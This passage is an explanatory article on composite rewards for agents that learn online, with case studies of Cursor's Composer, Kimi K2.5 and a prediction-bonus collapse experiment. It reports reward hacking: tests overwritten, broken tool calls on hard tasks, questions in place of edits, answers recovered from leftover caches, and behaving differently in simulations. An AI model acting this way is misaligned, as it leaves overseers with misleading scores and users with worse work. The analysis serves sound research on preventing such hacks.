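# Rewards that combine task success, efficiency and novelty in agents that learn as they work, and how agents exploit them

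## What a composite reward is, and how an agent tunes itself online

A composite reward combines several measurements of an AI agent's behaviour into a single number used to train the agent. One usually measures whether the agent completed its task. Another measures how much time or computation the agent used, or how many calls it made to other software, and designers often add one for how unfamiliar its behaviour or surroundings were. An agent here is a program that takes a series of actions, such as running code, searching the web or moving a robot arm, to reach a goal. Many recent agents are built around a large language model. Some keep learning while they work, so a flaw in the reward can change their behaviour within hours.

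### Reward, policy and proxy

Composite rewards are used in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which an agent acts, a scoring procedure grades the result, and an algorithm changes the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The grade is called the reward, and the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is called the policy. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to language models in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The situation is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The policy is the model itself, whose parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probability of every possible next token. The reward typically stays at zero until the text is complete, when a checker scores all of it.

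Training aims to maximise expected reward, the average over many attempts. Designers often cannot directly measure what they want from an agent, so they reward a measurable proxy. For example, passing a set of tests stands in for working software, and a user's decision to keep an edit stands in for the edit being good. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) formalises the gap between the proxy and the real goal. Its agent starts in a software environment that has states and actions but no goals. The agent invents its own practice tasks and trains on rewards that a language model helps to assign. The stated objective is to construct tasks and rewards so that a higher proxy score brings better performance on the unknown tasks that users will eventually set. Maximising the proxy does not guarantee this, because the result depends on how well a person or model built the proxy.

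### The basic formula

The simplest composite reward with all three ingredients is a weighted sum:

R = S − λC + βN

S is the success term, C the cost of the attempt and N its novelty. The weights λ and β set how much cost and novelty count relative to success. If λ is 0.1, a full unit of cost cancels a tenth of a success. For a single attempt S is commonly 1 or 0, so its average over many attempts equals the probability of success. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) follows this convention. C might be the share of a token budget the agent used, and N might be high for a state new to the agent and low for a familiar one. According to Yang and colleagues, developers who must balance several objectives in a language model typically use fixed weighted sums of this kind, although older work on reinforcement learning offers more principled ways to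 balance them.

Rewarding success alone can leave an agent with little to learn from, because success can be very rare. If a task takes 50 steps, each step has a 90% chance of going right and a single mistake ruins the result, about one attempt in 200 succeeds. An agent that fails every time always gets a reward of zero, so the algorithm has no basis for favoring one attempt over another. A novelty reward at least separates the attempts that reached somewhere new from those that did not. It also encourages an agent to keep exploring when it has a mediocre method that sometimes succeeds, which it might otherwise repeat without ever finding a better one. The efficiency term is there because a success reward gives the same 1 to a correct answer of 1,000 tokens and a correct answer of 30,000, though the second takes far more compute to produce.

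The novelty and efficiency terms serve different purposes. Designers usually want novelty only as a means of finding success, and would drop the novelty reward once the agent has found it. But they want the finished agent to be efficient. Yang and colleagues describe reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to a reward, as a way to speed up or steer learning without substantially changing which policy is best. An efficiency term fits that description badly because it is meant to change which policy is best.

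*MetaForge* (2026), an agent that can write new software tools for itself in the middle of a task, has a reward close to the basic formula. It adds together a binary score for a correct answer, an efficiency score that ranks the correct attempts against each other, a tool bonus and a bonus for correct formatting. The tool bonus is half a point for creating a tool that passes validation and half a point for reusing a tool the agent made earlier. The efficiency score and the tool bonus are gated, so only attempts with a correct answer receive them. The stated reason for gating the tool bonus is that the agent could otherwise earn it by producing trivial tools.

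Adding one term to a reward can make another necessary, as happened with Kimi K2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model can act as an orchestrator that hands parts of a task to sub-agents. On the outcome reward alone, training tended to get stuck in what Kimi's announcement calls serial collapse, in which a single agent does everything. The designers therefore added a reward for creating sub-agents. But an orchestrator can earn that reward by creating sub-agents that contribute nothing, so the designers added a third term, for sub-agents that finish their assigned work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the developers reduce the weights on both extra terms to zero during training, so that only the task outcome counts at the end. It also notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail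 for outsiders to reproduce the method, so it is hard to judge how much each term contributed.

### Reward hacking

The orchestrator with idle sub-agents is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written without doing what its designers wanted. The term does not imply an intention to cheat. Training makes any high-scoring behaviour more frequent. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes forms of reward hacking in language models that write code, including overwriting the tests, replacing the scoring function, deleting the checks inside a program and ending the program early so that it appears to pass.

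The best-known example is older than these models. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race.

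Later accounts describe the flaw differently. DeepMind (2020) presents the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide the agent toward the finish, which changed the best policy from racing to circling. According to OpenAI, the game did not directly reward progress around the course, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect it. In the notation above, that reward had no S, so adjusting the weights would not have helped. DeepMind's diagnosis still applies to composite rewards. An added reward is certain to leave the best policy unchanged only if it is "potential-based", which means roughly that the designer gives every situation a fixed value and rewards the agent for the change in value as it moves. A boat that circles back to its starting point then loses any added reward it gained along the way. Rewards for hitting targets that reappear are not potential-based,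 and penalties per step and bonuses for novelty generally aren't either.

Yang and colleagues conclude that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit, and that success-only rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. That seems right, but success-only rewards also bring back the problem that success is rare, and the tests that define success can themselves be faulty.

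### Trying, quitting and wandering

Changing only the weights can change what an agent learns, as an invented example shows. Suppose training can push an agent toward any of three policies on a programming task. "Try" makes a real attempt, succeeds 30 percent of the time, uses the whole budget and encounters little that is new. "Quit" submits an empty answer almost immediately. "Wander" opens unfamiliar files and tools until the budget runs out, and succeeds 5 percent of the time by luck. The three right-hand columns give the average reward.

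| Policy | S | C | N | λ = 0.1, β = 0.1 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.1 | λ = 0.1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.22** | −0.08 | 0.30 |
| Quit | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.005 | **−0.02** | −0.005 |
| Wander | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.04 | −0.26 | **0.40** |

With both weights at 0.1, trying earns the highest reward by a comfortable margin. If λ, the weight on the efficiency penalty, rises to 0.4, quitting earns the most, because the penalty for an honest attempt is now larger than its 30 percent chance of success is worth. If β, the weight on the novelty bonus, rises to 0.5 instead, wandering earns the most. The agent's ability is the same in all three columns. With β at 0.1, quitting overtakes trying at a λ of about 0.34. Wandering overtakes trying at a β of about 0.36, whatever λ is, because the two policies incur the same efficiency penalty.

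If both weights stay at the safe value of 0.1 but the task becomes so hard that trying succeeds only 3 percent of the time, the average reward for trying falls to 0.03 − 0.1 + 0.02 = −0.05. Quitting still earns −0.005. If wandering no longer succeeds by luck, it earns −0.01, and quitting is the best of the three. (If wandering still succeeded 5 percent of the time, it would earn 0.04 and be the best, but it would then solve the task more often than trying does.) At these weights, trying beats quitting only when it succeeds more than 7.5 percent of the time. Weights that are safe on easy tasks therefore fail on hard ones, and most training sets contain both. The risk is probably greatest at the start of training, because an agent that could have learned to succeed 30 percent of the time may begin at 3 percent and learn to quit before it improves.

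Designers sometimes set up this threshold on purpose. The code editor Cursor has a model named Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. This is a success term minus a fixed penalty, and it is negative when the chance of acceptance is below 25 percent, so staying silent then scores higher. The model they trained, with a more elaborate reward, made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, that implies almost exactly as many accepted suggestions as before. Staying silent is appropriate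 for an autocomplete model that cannot predict the next edit, but the same arithmetic leads an agent to quit when it has been told to repair a program and should keep trying.

One protection is to penalize inefficiency only where the agent already succeeds often. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method, Toggle, that enforces a token budget on a problem only once the model's average accuracy on it passes a threshold. A correct answer that exceeds an enforced budget gets no reward. Toggle also alternates these phases with phases that have no budget, because the developers had found that models trained under rigid budgets kept cutting their reasoning short even when they later had room for more. On an earlier model, K2 Thinking, Toggle reduced output by 25 to 30 percent with a negligible effect on performance.

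Another option, which needs no cost term, is to use reinforcement learning's discount factor, which shrinks a reward slightly for every step before it arrives. With a factor of 0.9999, a success after ten thousand tokens is worth about 0.37 instead of 1. Failure is still worth zero, so if the agent is rewarded only for success, it can never earn more by quitting than by trying. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all language model training sets the factor to 1, which turns discounting off, and that using it to control length is largely unexplored.

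### How GRPO turns scores into changes

A training algorithm uses the reward to update the agent. For language models, the usual choices are PPO and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). PPO, the older method, trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which instead compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same question, saving the memory and computation that a second large model would need. When each answer gets one score at the end, GRPO works as follows.

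1. The current model writes a group of answers to one question. The DeepSeekMath developers used 64.
2. A reward function scores every answer in the group.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The quotient is the answer's advantage.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make every token of an answer with a positive advantage more likely and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less likely, more strongly the larger the advantage.

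Two further mechanisms discourage large changes to the model. One caps how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and the other penalises the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself.

If two answers in a group of eight are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often on hard problems when the reward measures only success, which is a practical reason for adding other terms.

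The division in step 4 is contentious. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that it favours questions on which the answers vary little in correctness. If one answer in 64 is right, its advantage is about 7.9; if half are right, each correct answer gets 1. Some researchers have proposed leaving the division out for this reason. But that gives less weight to questions where a model that almost always fails has found a rare solution, and the model may well need to learn from those. The training objective in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* subtracts the mean and does not divide. The division also matters for composite rewards because it can cancel the weight on a secondary term, as happened with an agent rewarded for predicting its surroundings.

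### Learning on the job

Online tuning means changing an agent's parameters based on the results of the tasks it is currently working on. By contrast, developers commonly train a model, freeze its parameters and then release it.

Many agents that appear to tune themselves online only keep notes, or a record of earlier attempts, and reread them before the next task. *PARL* (2025) tests an agent of this type, which plays simple games with a history of past episodes and rewards in its prompt. At blackjack it averaged a reward of 0.2 with its full history, against −0.09 with no history and −0.12 when the rewards in the history were random. So the agent did use the rewards, and it needed far fewer practice games than conventionally trained agents, though it did worse than all of them in a taxi-driving game. The language model only read the rewards as text. Its parameters did not change, so deleting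 the history would delete what the agent had learned. Online tuning uses the reward to calculate an update to the parameters, so the reward still has an effect after the attempt that earned it is no longer in the prompt.

Robots can tune themselves on their own experience. The robot acts, sensors or a separate checker score the outcome, the algorithm updates the policy from the recorded attempts, and the robot continues with the new policy. Real attempts are slow and an untrained robot seldom succeeds, so designers have a strong incentive to reward it for reaching unfamiliar states. Agents in software environments can learn in the same way, as Zhai and colleagues' agent does. Zhai and colleagues note that each attempt by an agent that uses tools over many steps also takes a lot of computation and costs a lot of money.

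A model can also train on the problems it has to solve, which is called test-time reinforcement learning. Often there is no answer key, so the model writes many solutions and these are scored by a substitute measure, such as agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. After some rounds of updates, the model answers again. In other cases, a program can measure how good a solution is without knowing the best one. The model may then train on a single problem, and the developers keep the best solution it finds, even if its typical attempt remains poor.

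The remaining setting is a product in daily use, Cursor's Composer, a model that writes and edits code on a programmer's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains the model on interactions with its users. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards and computes new parameters. It then evaluates the updated model and releases it if it finds no significant regression. A cycle takes about five hours. The short cycle matters because the update works best on data from the version being updated. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues warn that older data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

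Cursor argues for training on live users because people are harder to simulate than computers. Simulating a programmer introduces errors that training on real ones avoids. But real programmers don't give Cursor a reward directly. They keep an edit, delete it, or reply in annoyance, and Cursor has to decide what reward to assign to each reaction.

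## A coding agent trained on its users' reactions: Cursor's Composer

In March 2026, Cursor explained how it trains Composer on live users and described two ways the model had learned to avoid bad scores. The company is the only source for these events. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, which announced the sale in August (Cursor, 2026), and the product was renamed Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

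### From reactions to rewards

Each five-hour cycle of rewards, updating and evaluation begins when software in the editor records what users do with Composer's work. Before release, a new version has to pass evaluations that include CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' coding sessions, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

Cursor has not published which user reactions count toward Composer's reward or how heavily each is weighted. In a forum reply to the feature request *Train on anonymized “successful user-correction” events*, the company mentions accepted and rejected edits, follow-up behaviour and explicit feedback. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around the model. Keep Rate is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after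 a fixed time. For the other measure, a language model reads the user's replies and judges whether the user was satisfied, treating a move to the next feature as a good sign and a pasted error message as a bad one. Both measures could serve as rewards, but Heule and Katz present them as test metrics, and Cursor has not confirmed that Composer trains on them. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, would not describe the reward signal beyond saying that the live training uses signs that a user was happy or sad.

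Training on live users also rules out the group comparison that GRPO relies on, because each request produces only one attempt. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, told Sequoia Capital that in simulated training a model might make 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, which gives a much more precise signal. With one attempt, it is hard to tell whether the user's reaction reflects the quality of the work, the difficulty of the request or the user's mood. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is noisy and that they need large batches of data to see progress.

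Cursor reports results for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, in which different users get different versions of a product. Edits that persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3 percent. These are modest gains in things users plausibly care about. Cursor does not give the number of users, the length of the test or any margin of error. If persistence and dissatisfaction were also part of the reward, the test shows mainly that training improved the measures it was designed to improve.

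An agent can also improve such figures by avoiding risky edits, because more of its remaining edits will persist and it can usually ask a question faster than it can write code. Composer did learn to do this at one point, so it is a reasonable worry here. Cursor does not report how often each version edited code during the test, so outsiders cannot tell whether this contributed.

### Broken tool calls

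Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as reading a file or running a command. Some calls are invalid, for example because they name a tool that does not exist. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward.

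Training could encourage broken calls even though the developers had discarded them from the training data. In the simplest algorithms of this kind, discarding an attempt has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, because neither changes the parameters. Suppose a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets −1. On a task that Composer completes 20 percent of the time, genuine attempts average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training makes them less likely. Broken calls then become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one. On a task that Composer completes 90 percent of the time, genuine attempts average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and broken calls become less likely. This fits Cursor's account, in which the broken calls appeared on tasks that Composer would probably have failed.

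Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call receives the same penalty as a failure, a genuine attempt with any chance of success scores better on average.

This kind of penalty gets weaker as tasks get longer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) explains that one bad call among hundreds barely changes the final reward, and that the reward does not show where the mistake was. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a correction aimed at the mistake. If the model calls a tool that isn't available, for example, the training system inserts a hint at that point, such as a reminder of the available tools, and computes the model's probabilities with the hint. It then trains the model, without the hint, to move toward those probabilities for that turn only. Cursor still uses the reward for the whole task.

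### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes. If Composer asks a clarifying question, it writes no code, so this part of the reward can't penalise it. Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky, and it edited less and less.

A little arithmetic shows why. Let a good edit earn a, let a bad edit cost b, and let a question score 0. If the chance of a good edit is p, the average reward for editing is

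pa − (1 − p)b

This is below zero when p is less than b/(a + b), so asking then scores higher. If the penalty for a bad edit equals the reward for a good one, Composer should ask whenever its chance of a good edit is below 50 percent. If the penalty is three times the reward, the threshold rises to 75 percent. The same threshold applies to the broken calls, which also scored zero. Cursor has not published a and b for Composer. The nearest figures are the simplified 0.75 and 0.25 for its autocomplete model, Tab, which put the threshold at 25 percent. Jackson and colleagues write that Tab's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to make more suggestions.

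Jackson and colleagues report that editing rates drop precipitously if left alone, and that "the incentive never reverses" because of a quirk in the reward function. By this arithmetic, the rate should instead fall for a while and then settle, because editing still has the higher expected reward on tasks where Composer is likely to do well. They do not explain the quirk, but perhaps this part of the reward penalized bad edits and gave nothing for good ones. If a is zero, the threshold becomes b/b, or 100 percent, and asking a question has a higher expected reward than any edit that might be bad.

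Alternatively, Composer may have received credit for what happened after the user replied. Suppose an edit has a 90 percent chance of being good now and a 95 percent chance once the user has answered a question. If asking carries no penalty, the model can expect a higher reward by asking first, even though it would probably have succeeded without the answer. The same is true of each further question, as long as the answer helps even slightly. Either explanation would account for the decline that Cursor describes, and the published information does not establish which is right, if either is.

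Penalising every question would stop the decline but make the agent worse, because real requests are often vague and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a prompt is ambiguous. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives a median prompt length of 390 characters for CursorBench, against 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks it is compared with. A small penalty for each question would discourage only the less useful ones. If the penalty is c and a question raises the chance of a good edit from p to p′, asking increases the expected reward only when (p′ − p)(a + b) is greater than c. With Tab's illustrative values and a penalty of 0.1, a question would have to raise the chance of a good edit by more than ten percentage points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends rewarding appropriate clarifying questions and penalising excessive ones. This is difficult in practice,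 since someone has to estimate how much a question helped.

Cursor says only that it modified the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. It tests for mistakes in both directions. One of its evaluations covers ambiguous prompts, and another checks whether the model leaves the code unchanged when a user only asks about it.

### The reward terms in Composer 2

Before Composer reaches users, Cursor trains it on simulated coding tasks, and it has published more about the reward for this stage. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a reward for code that is correct, succinct and follows good engineering practice. Cursor also rewards coding style and communication, and penalises poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and not finishing its items. Users' reactions influence this stage indirectly. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that feedback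 and A/B tests help the company decide which behaviours its evaluations, training tasks and rewards should target.

The efficiency term is a penalty with a published formula:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x measures the agent's effort as a weighted combination of the tokens used for thinking, tool calls, tool output and the final message, plus the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The constants k and q determine how quickly the curve flattens. At first, each extra unit of effort adds about one unit to the penalty, and later units add less and less.

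With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of effort add 2 to the penalty, while three more units after the agent has already spent 99 add about 0.3. The total penalty at 99 units is 18, whereas a straight-line penalty with the same initial slope would be 99. Cursor reasons that extra effort is more noticeable on an easy task than on one that takes hundreds of tool calls. The curve also reduces the danger that a penalty strong enough to speed up easy tasks will make hard ones not worth attempting. Some danger remains because a long attempt is still penalized more than giving up immediately. In its description of the penalty, Cursor does not give k, q or the weights inside x, or say whether failed attempts are penalized too.

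Cursor credits the penalty with teaching the model efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once. But during training the model also began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes stopped using any tool but the terminal. Cursor watches for such unwanted behaviour during training and occasionally adds a reward term to correct it. It does not explain what caused either habit. The comments could be a side effect of the length penalty if thinking tokens are penalised more than code tokens, because the model could then reduce its penalty by moving its reasoning into the code. Checking this guess would require the penalty's weights, which Cursor has not published.

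Cursor does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, because doing so can give these secondary terms too much influence. When every attempt in a group is equally correct, their scores differ only because of length or style. Dividing would then turn a difference of a thousandth of a point into advantages as large as those between right and wrong answers.

Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on CursorBench, compared with 44.2 percent for Composer 1.5. The extra terms therefore did not prevent a large improvement, but Cursor has not published a comparison showing what each contributed.

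### Did users catch the hacks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live users makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. They write that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

The two hacks they describe only weakly support this. Cursor caught the excessive questions through monitoring, and its post includes a chart of Composer's editing rate over time. Cursor does not say who or what caught the broken tool calls. Heule and Katz describe automatic alerts that go off when tool errors rise well above the usual level for a given model and tool. Such an alert could have caught the broken calls, but they do not mention the incident. Cursor does not report that a user's complaint exposed either hack.

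Cursor was discarding the examples with broken calls, so users' reactions to them never became a negative reward and could hardly have corrected the model through training. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That is correct, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want, and learning from live users does not guarantee that it will.

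Cheating in simulations is sometimes noticed too. In some of Composer 2.5's practice tasks, the model has to rebuild a feature that was deleted from working software. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and reverse-engineered its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor found these workarounds with agentic monitoring tools.

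Training with real users does avoid some problems of simulated tasks. Artificial tasks can contain leftover traces of a deleted answer, but a programmer's request for a new feature usually doesn't involve one. Cassano also told Sequoia Capital that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in it, a problem that training in the real product avoids. The drawback, as Dzhulgakov pointed out in the same interview, is that a failed live attempt gives a user a bad experience, while a failed simulated one wastes some computing time.

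Reactions from users will probably also arrive more slowly. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer now gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect agents to work in the background on longer tasks and check in with the user only every few hours or less. They expect this feedback to be clearer because the user will judge finished work. But a new hack could then affect many more hours of work before users' reactions reveal it, whereas Cursor can count edits and broken tool calls as they happen.

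## An agent paid for predicting its surroundings, and why a small weight did not protect it

Cursor avoids dividing by the group's standard deviation because the division can give secondary terms too much influence. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), Yu Wang, an independent researcher, gave language model agents a small bonus for correctly predicting what they would see next. With the division in place, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly and stopped completing their tasks. Cutting the weight on the bonus to a tenth made no difference, because the division cancels the weight whenever every attempt in a group fails.

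### The experiment

When success is rare, a common remedy is to reward the agent for something it can get right at every step. Prediction is a natural choice because an agent that can predict the results of its actions should also plan better.

Most runs took place in ALFWorld, a text-only household simulation. The agent has 50 steps to carry out an instruction, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Success earned 10 points, failure earned 0, and each invalid action subtracted 0.1. Wang repeated the main tests in WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent has 15 steps to buy a product and earns between 0 and 1 points depending on how well the product matches a request. The agents were Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

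At each step the agent wrote a short prediction along with its action: where it would be, whether it would see any objects, and what state a container would be in. A simple program compared the prediction with what happened and gave it a score, q, between 0 and 1. The bonus for step t was

λ(q<sub>t</sub> − q<sub>t−1</sub>), with λ = 0.1

The agent therefore gained reward when its predictions improved from one step to the next and lost reward when they got worse. Over a whole attempt, these gains and losses added up to the difference between the first score and the last. The total bonus could never exceed 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

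The study has 74 training runs, most of which change one thing about how the agent receives the prediction signal. Wang registered predictions by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each one before the run finished. Several were wrong. For example, Wang expected the 8B model to hold out longest, but the 4B model did.

### Perfect predictions and no finished tasks

Every ALFWorld run that combined this bonus with the usual division collapsed, except those in which Wang withdrew the bonus early or left the all-fail groups out of training. The table gives the final models' success rates on 140 games and the training step at which a periodic check first found no successes.

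| Model | Success without the bonus | Success with the bonus | First check at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 17.9% | 0.0% | step 30 |
| 4B | 42.9% | 0.7% | step 85 |
| 8B | 45.0% | 0.0% | step 65 |

The success rates of the two larger models rose to peaks of 34 and 41 percent around steps 20 to 25, so the bonus appeared to be working at that point. The rates began to decline steadily between steps 45 and 50.

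Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7B model alongside a healthy one. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per game, against 4.6 for the healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93 percent of the time, against 21 percent. It used all 50 steps, and all its predictions were correct. Only 0.5 percent of its actions were invalid, against 17.3 percent for the healthy agent, so it looked better on most of the surface measures a developer might log.

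The title refers to an old puzzle about theories on which the brain tries to minimise surprise: why doesn't an animal with such a brain retreat to a dark room, where nothing surprising happens? Wang's agents did more or less that. (The noisy-television problem is the reverse, in which an agent paid for failed predictions gets stuck on something unpredictable.)

The collapsed agents did not recover. Once every prediction is right, q stops changing and the bonus is zero. Every attempt fails, so the success term doesn't guide learning either, and nothing in the reward favours leaving the room. Wang ran one collapsed agent for 50 more steps without the division, and it had no successes in any of 11 checks. Slowly reducing λ to zero also failed, because the decline began while λ was still about 0.068. A faster reduction, finished while the agent was still improving, left it with a success rate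 of 40 percent, so the timing decided whether the reduction worked in Wang's setting. Moonshot also reduced the weights on its extra terms to zero when it trained Kimi K2.5.

### Why the weight cancels

Suppose that four attempts at one task all fail. They get the same success reward, so only the bonus differs. Let b be an attempt's bonus before weighting. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, and since λ multiplies every reward in the group, it multiplies the standard deviation too:

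A = (λb − λb̄) / (λσ<sub>b</sub>) = (b − b̄) / σ<sub>b</sub>

Here A is the advantage, and b̄ and σ<sub>b</sub> are the average and standard deviation of b in the group. λ no longer appears in the formula. The invented numbers below show the same thing.

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.224 |
| Reward at λ = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.0224 |
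| Reward at λ = 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.00224 |
| Advantage at either λ | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 | |

Without the bonus, a single success among the four attempts would have had an advantage of 1.73. So training reinforces the best predictor among four failures almost as strongly as it would a real success.

Implementations add a tiny constant, ε, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancelling is not quite exact. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, give the exact form for groups in which all attempts get the same main reward:

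A = (b − b̄) / (σ<sub>b</sub> + ε/λ)

With the usual ε of 0.000001 and the numbers in the table, λ would have to fall to about 0.0000045 before the advantages halved. A designer who lowers λ from 0.1 to 0.03 and then to 0.01 would see almost no change.

A small weight does limit the bonus's effect in groups that contain both successes and failures. Suppose attempt 1 succeeds and earns 10 points, while the bonuses stay as they are at λ = 0.1. The standard deviation rises to about 4.3. Attempt 1 now has an advantage of 1.73, and the three failures have −0.582, −0.577 and −0.573. The bonus still separates the failures, but by less than 0.01, and a smaller λ would narrow the gap further.

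The harm from the cancelling therefore depends on how many groups contain no success. If the tasks are equally hard, an agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time will fail all four attempts in about 66 percent of groups, and one that succeeds 40 percent of the time will do so in 13 percent. Training on all-fail groups makes the agent more predictable and less successful, which produces more all-fail groups. Wang estimates that their share rose from about 65 percent to more than 90 percent in the original collapsed run and fell to about 25 percent in healthy runs. In a run with groups of eight, where Wang measured the share directly, it reached 100 percent and stayed there.

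### When every attempt succeeds

The weight cancels in the opposite situation too. Alibaba's MAI Team derives this case in *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which describes an agent that plans and carries out tasks on a phone. If every attempt succeeds and the reward is 1 − λC, where C is the cost of the attempt, the advantage is approximately

A = −(C − C̄) / σ<sub>C</sub>

Again λ cancels out, and so does the size of the differences in token count, leaving only their relative spacing. If four correct attempts take 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 tokens, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as if they had taken 1,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000. The Alibaba team warns that such large advantages weaken the emphasis on success and may shorten attempts too much, so it limits the effect by setting a minimum for the divisor.

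All-success groups are probably less dangerous than all-fail groups. If the agent cuts so many corners that some attempts fail, the group becomes mixed, the success term dominates again, and training discourages the shortcuts. All-fail groups have no such correction, because behaviour that causes more failures leaves even less of a success signal to counter the bonus. But the correction works only if the success term reflects the failure. An agent that skips a check its tests don't cover will keep earning reward for the saving.

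All-fail groups are most common early in training or on hard tasks, and all-success groups late in training or on easy ones. A designer who tests a weight only when most groups are mixed could miss both cases.

### Why a small total did not help

The small total of Wang's bonus did not make it safe, because the training software treated each step as a separate sample instead of comparing totals. It normalised all the steps in a group together, up to 200 for four attempts of 50 steps.

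For example, an agent's prediction score q might be 0.9 in a familiar room, fall to 0.3 when it steps into an unfamiliar one, and return to 0.9 at the next step. The bonuses for these two changes are −0.06 and +0.06, which add up to zero. But if q does not change at any of the other 198 steps in the group, the standard deviation of the bonuses is only 0.006. The step into the unfamiliar room therefore gets an advantage of −10 and the following step gets +10, whatever the agent did there. With 25 such visits in the group instead of one, the advantages would be −2 and +2, so the pressure against entering an unfamiliar room grows as such visits become rarer.

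This picture is simplified, but the sizes are realistic. In all-fail groups, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without the division. Four numbers normalised together can't produce an advantage above 2, so the larger values also confirm that the software was pooling steps.

Gwak and Ritter make the same distinction about their own bonus, which adds at most 0.05 to a main reward of 1 or −1. The bonus is too small to lift an attempt with the lower main reward above one with the higher, but its small size does not limit its effect on the advantages.

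### The guarantee of potential-based shaping

Wang's bonus resembles the potential-based rewards that came up with the boat race, which cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this guarantee for an extra reward of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state the agent moves to, γ is the discount factor, and Φ(s) is the potential, the fixed value that the designer gives to state s.

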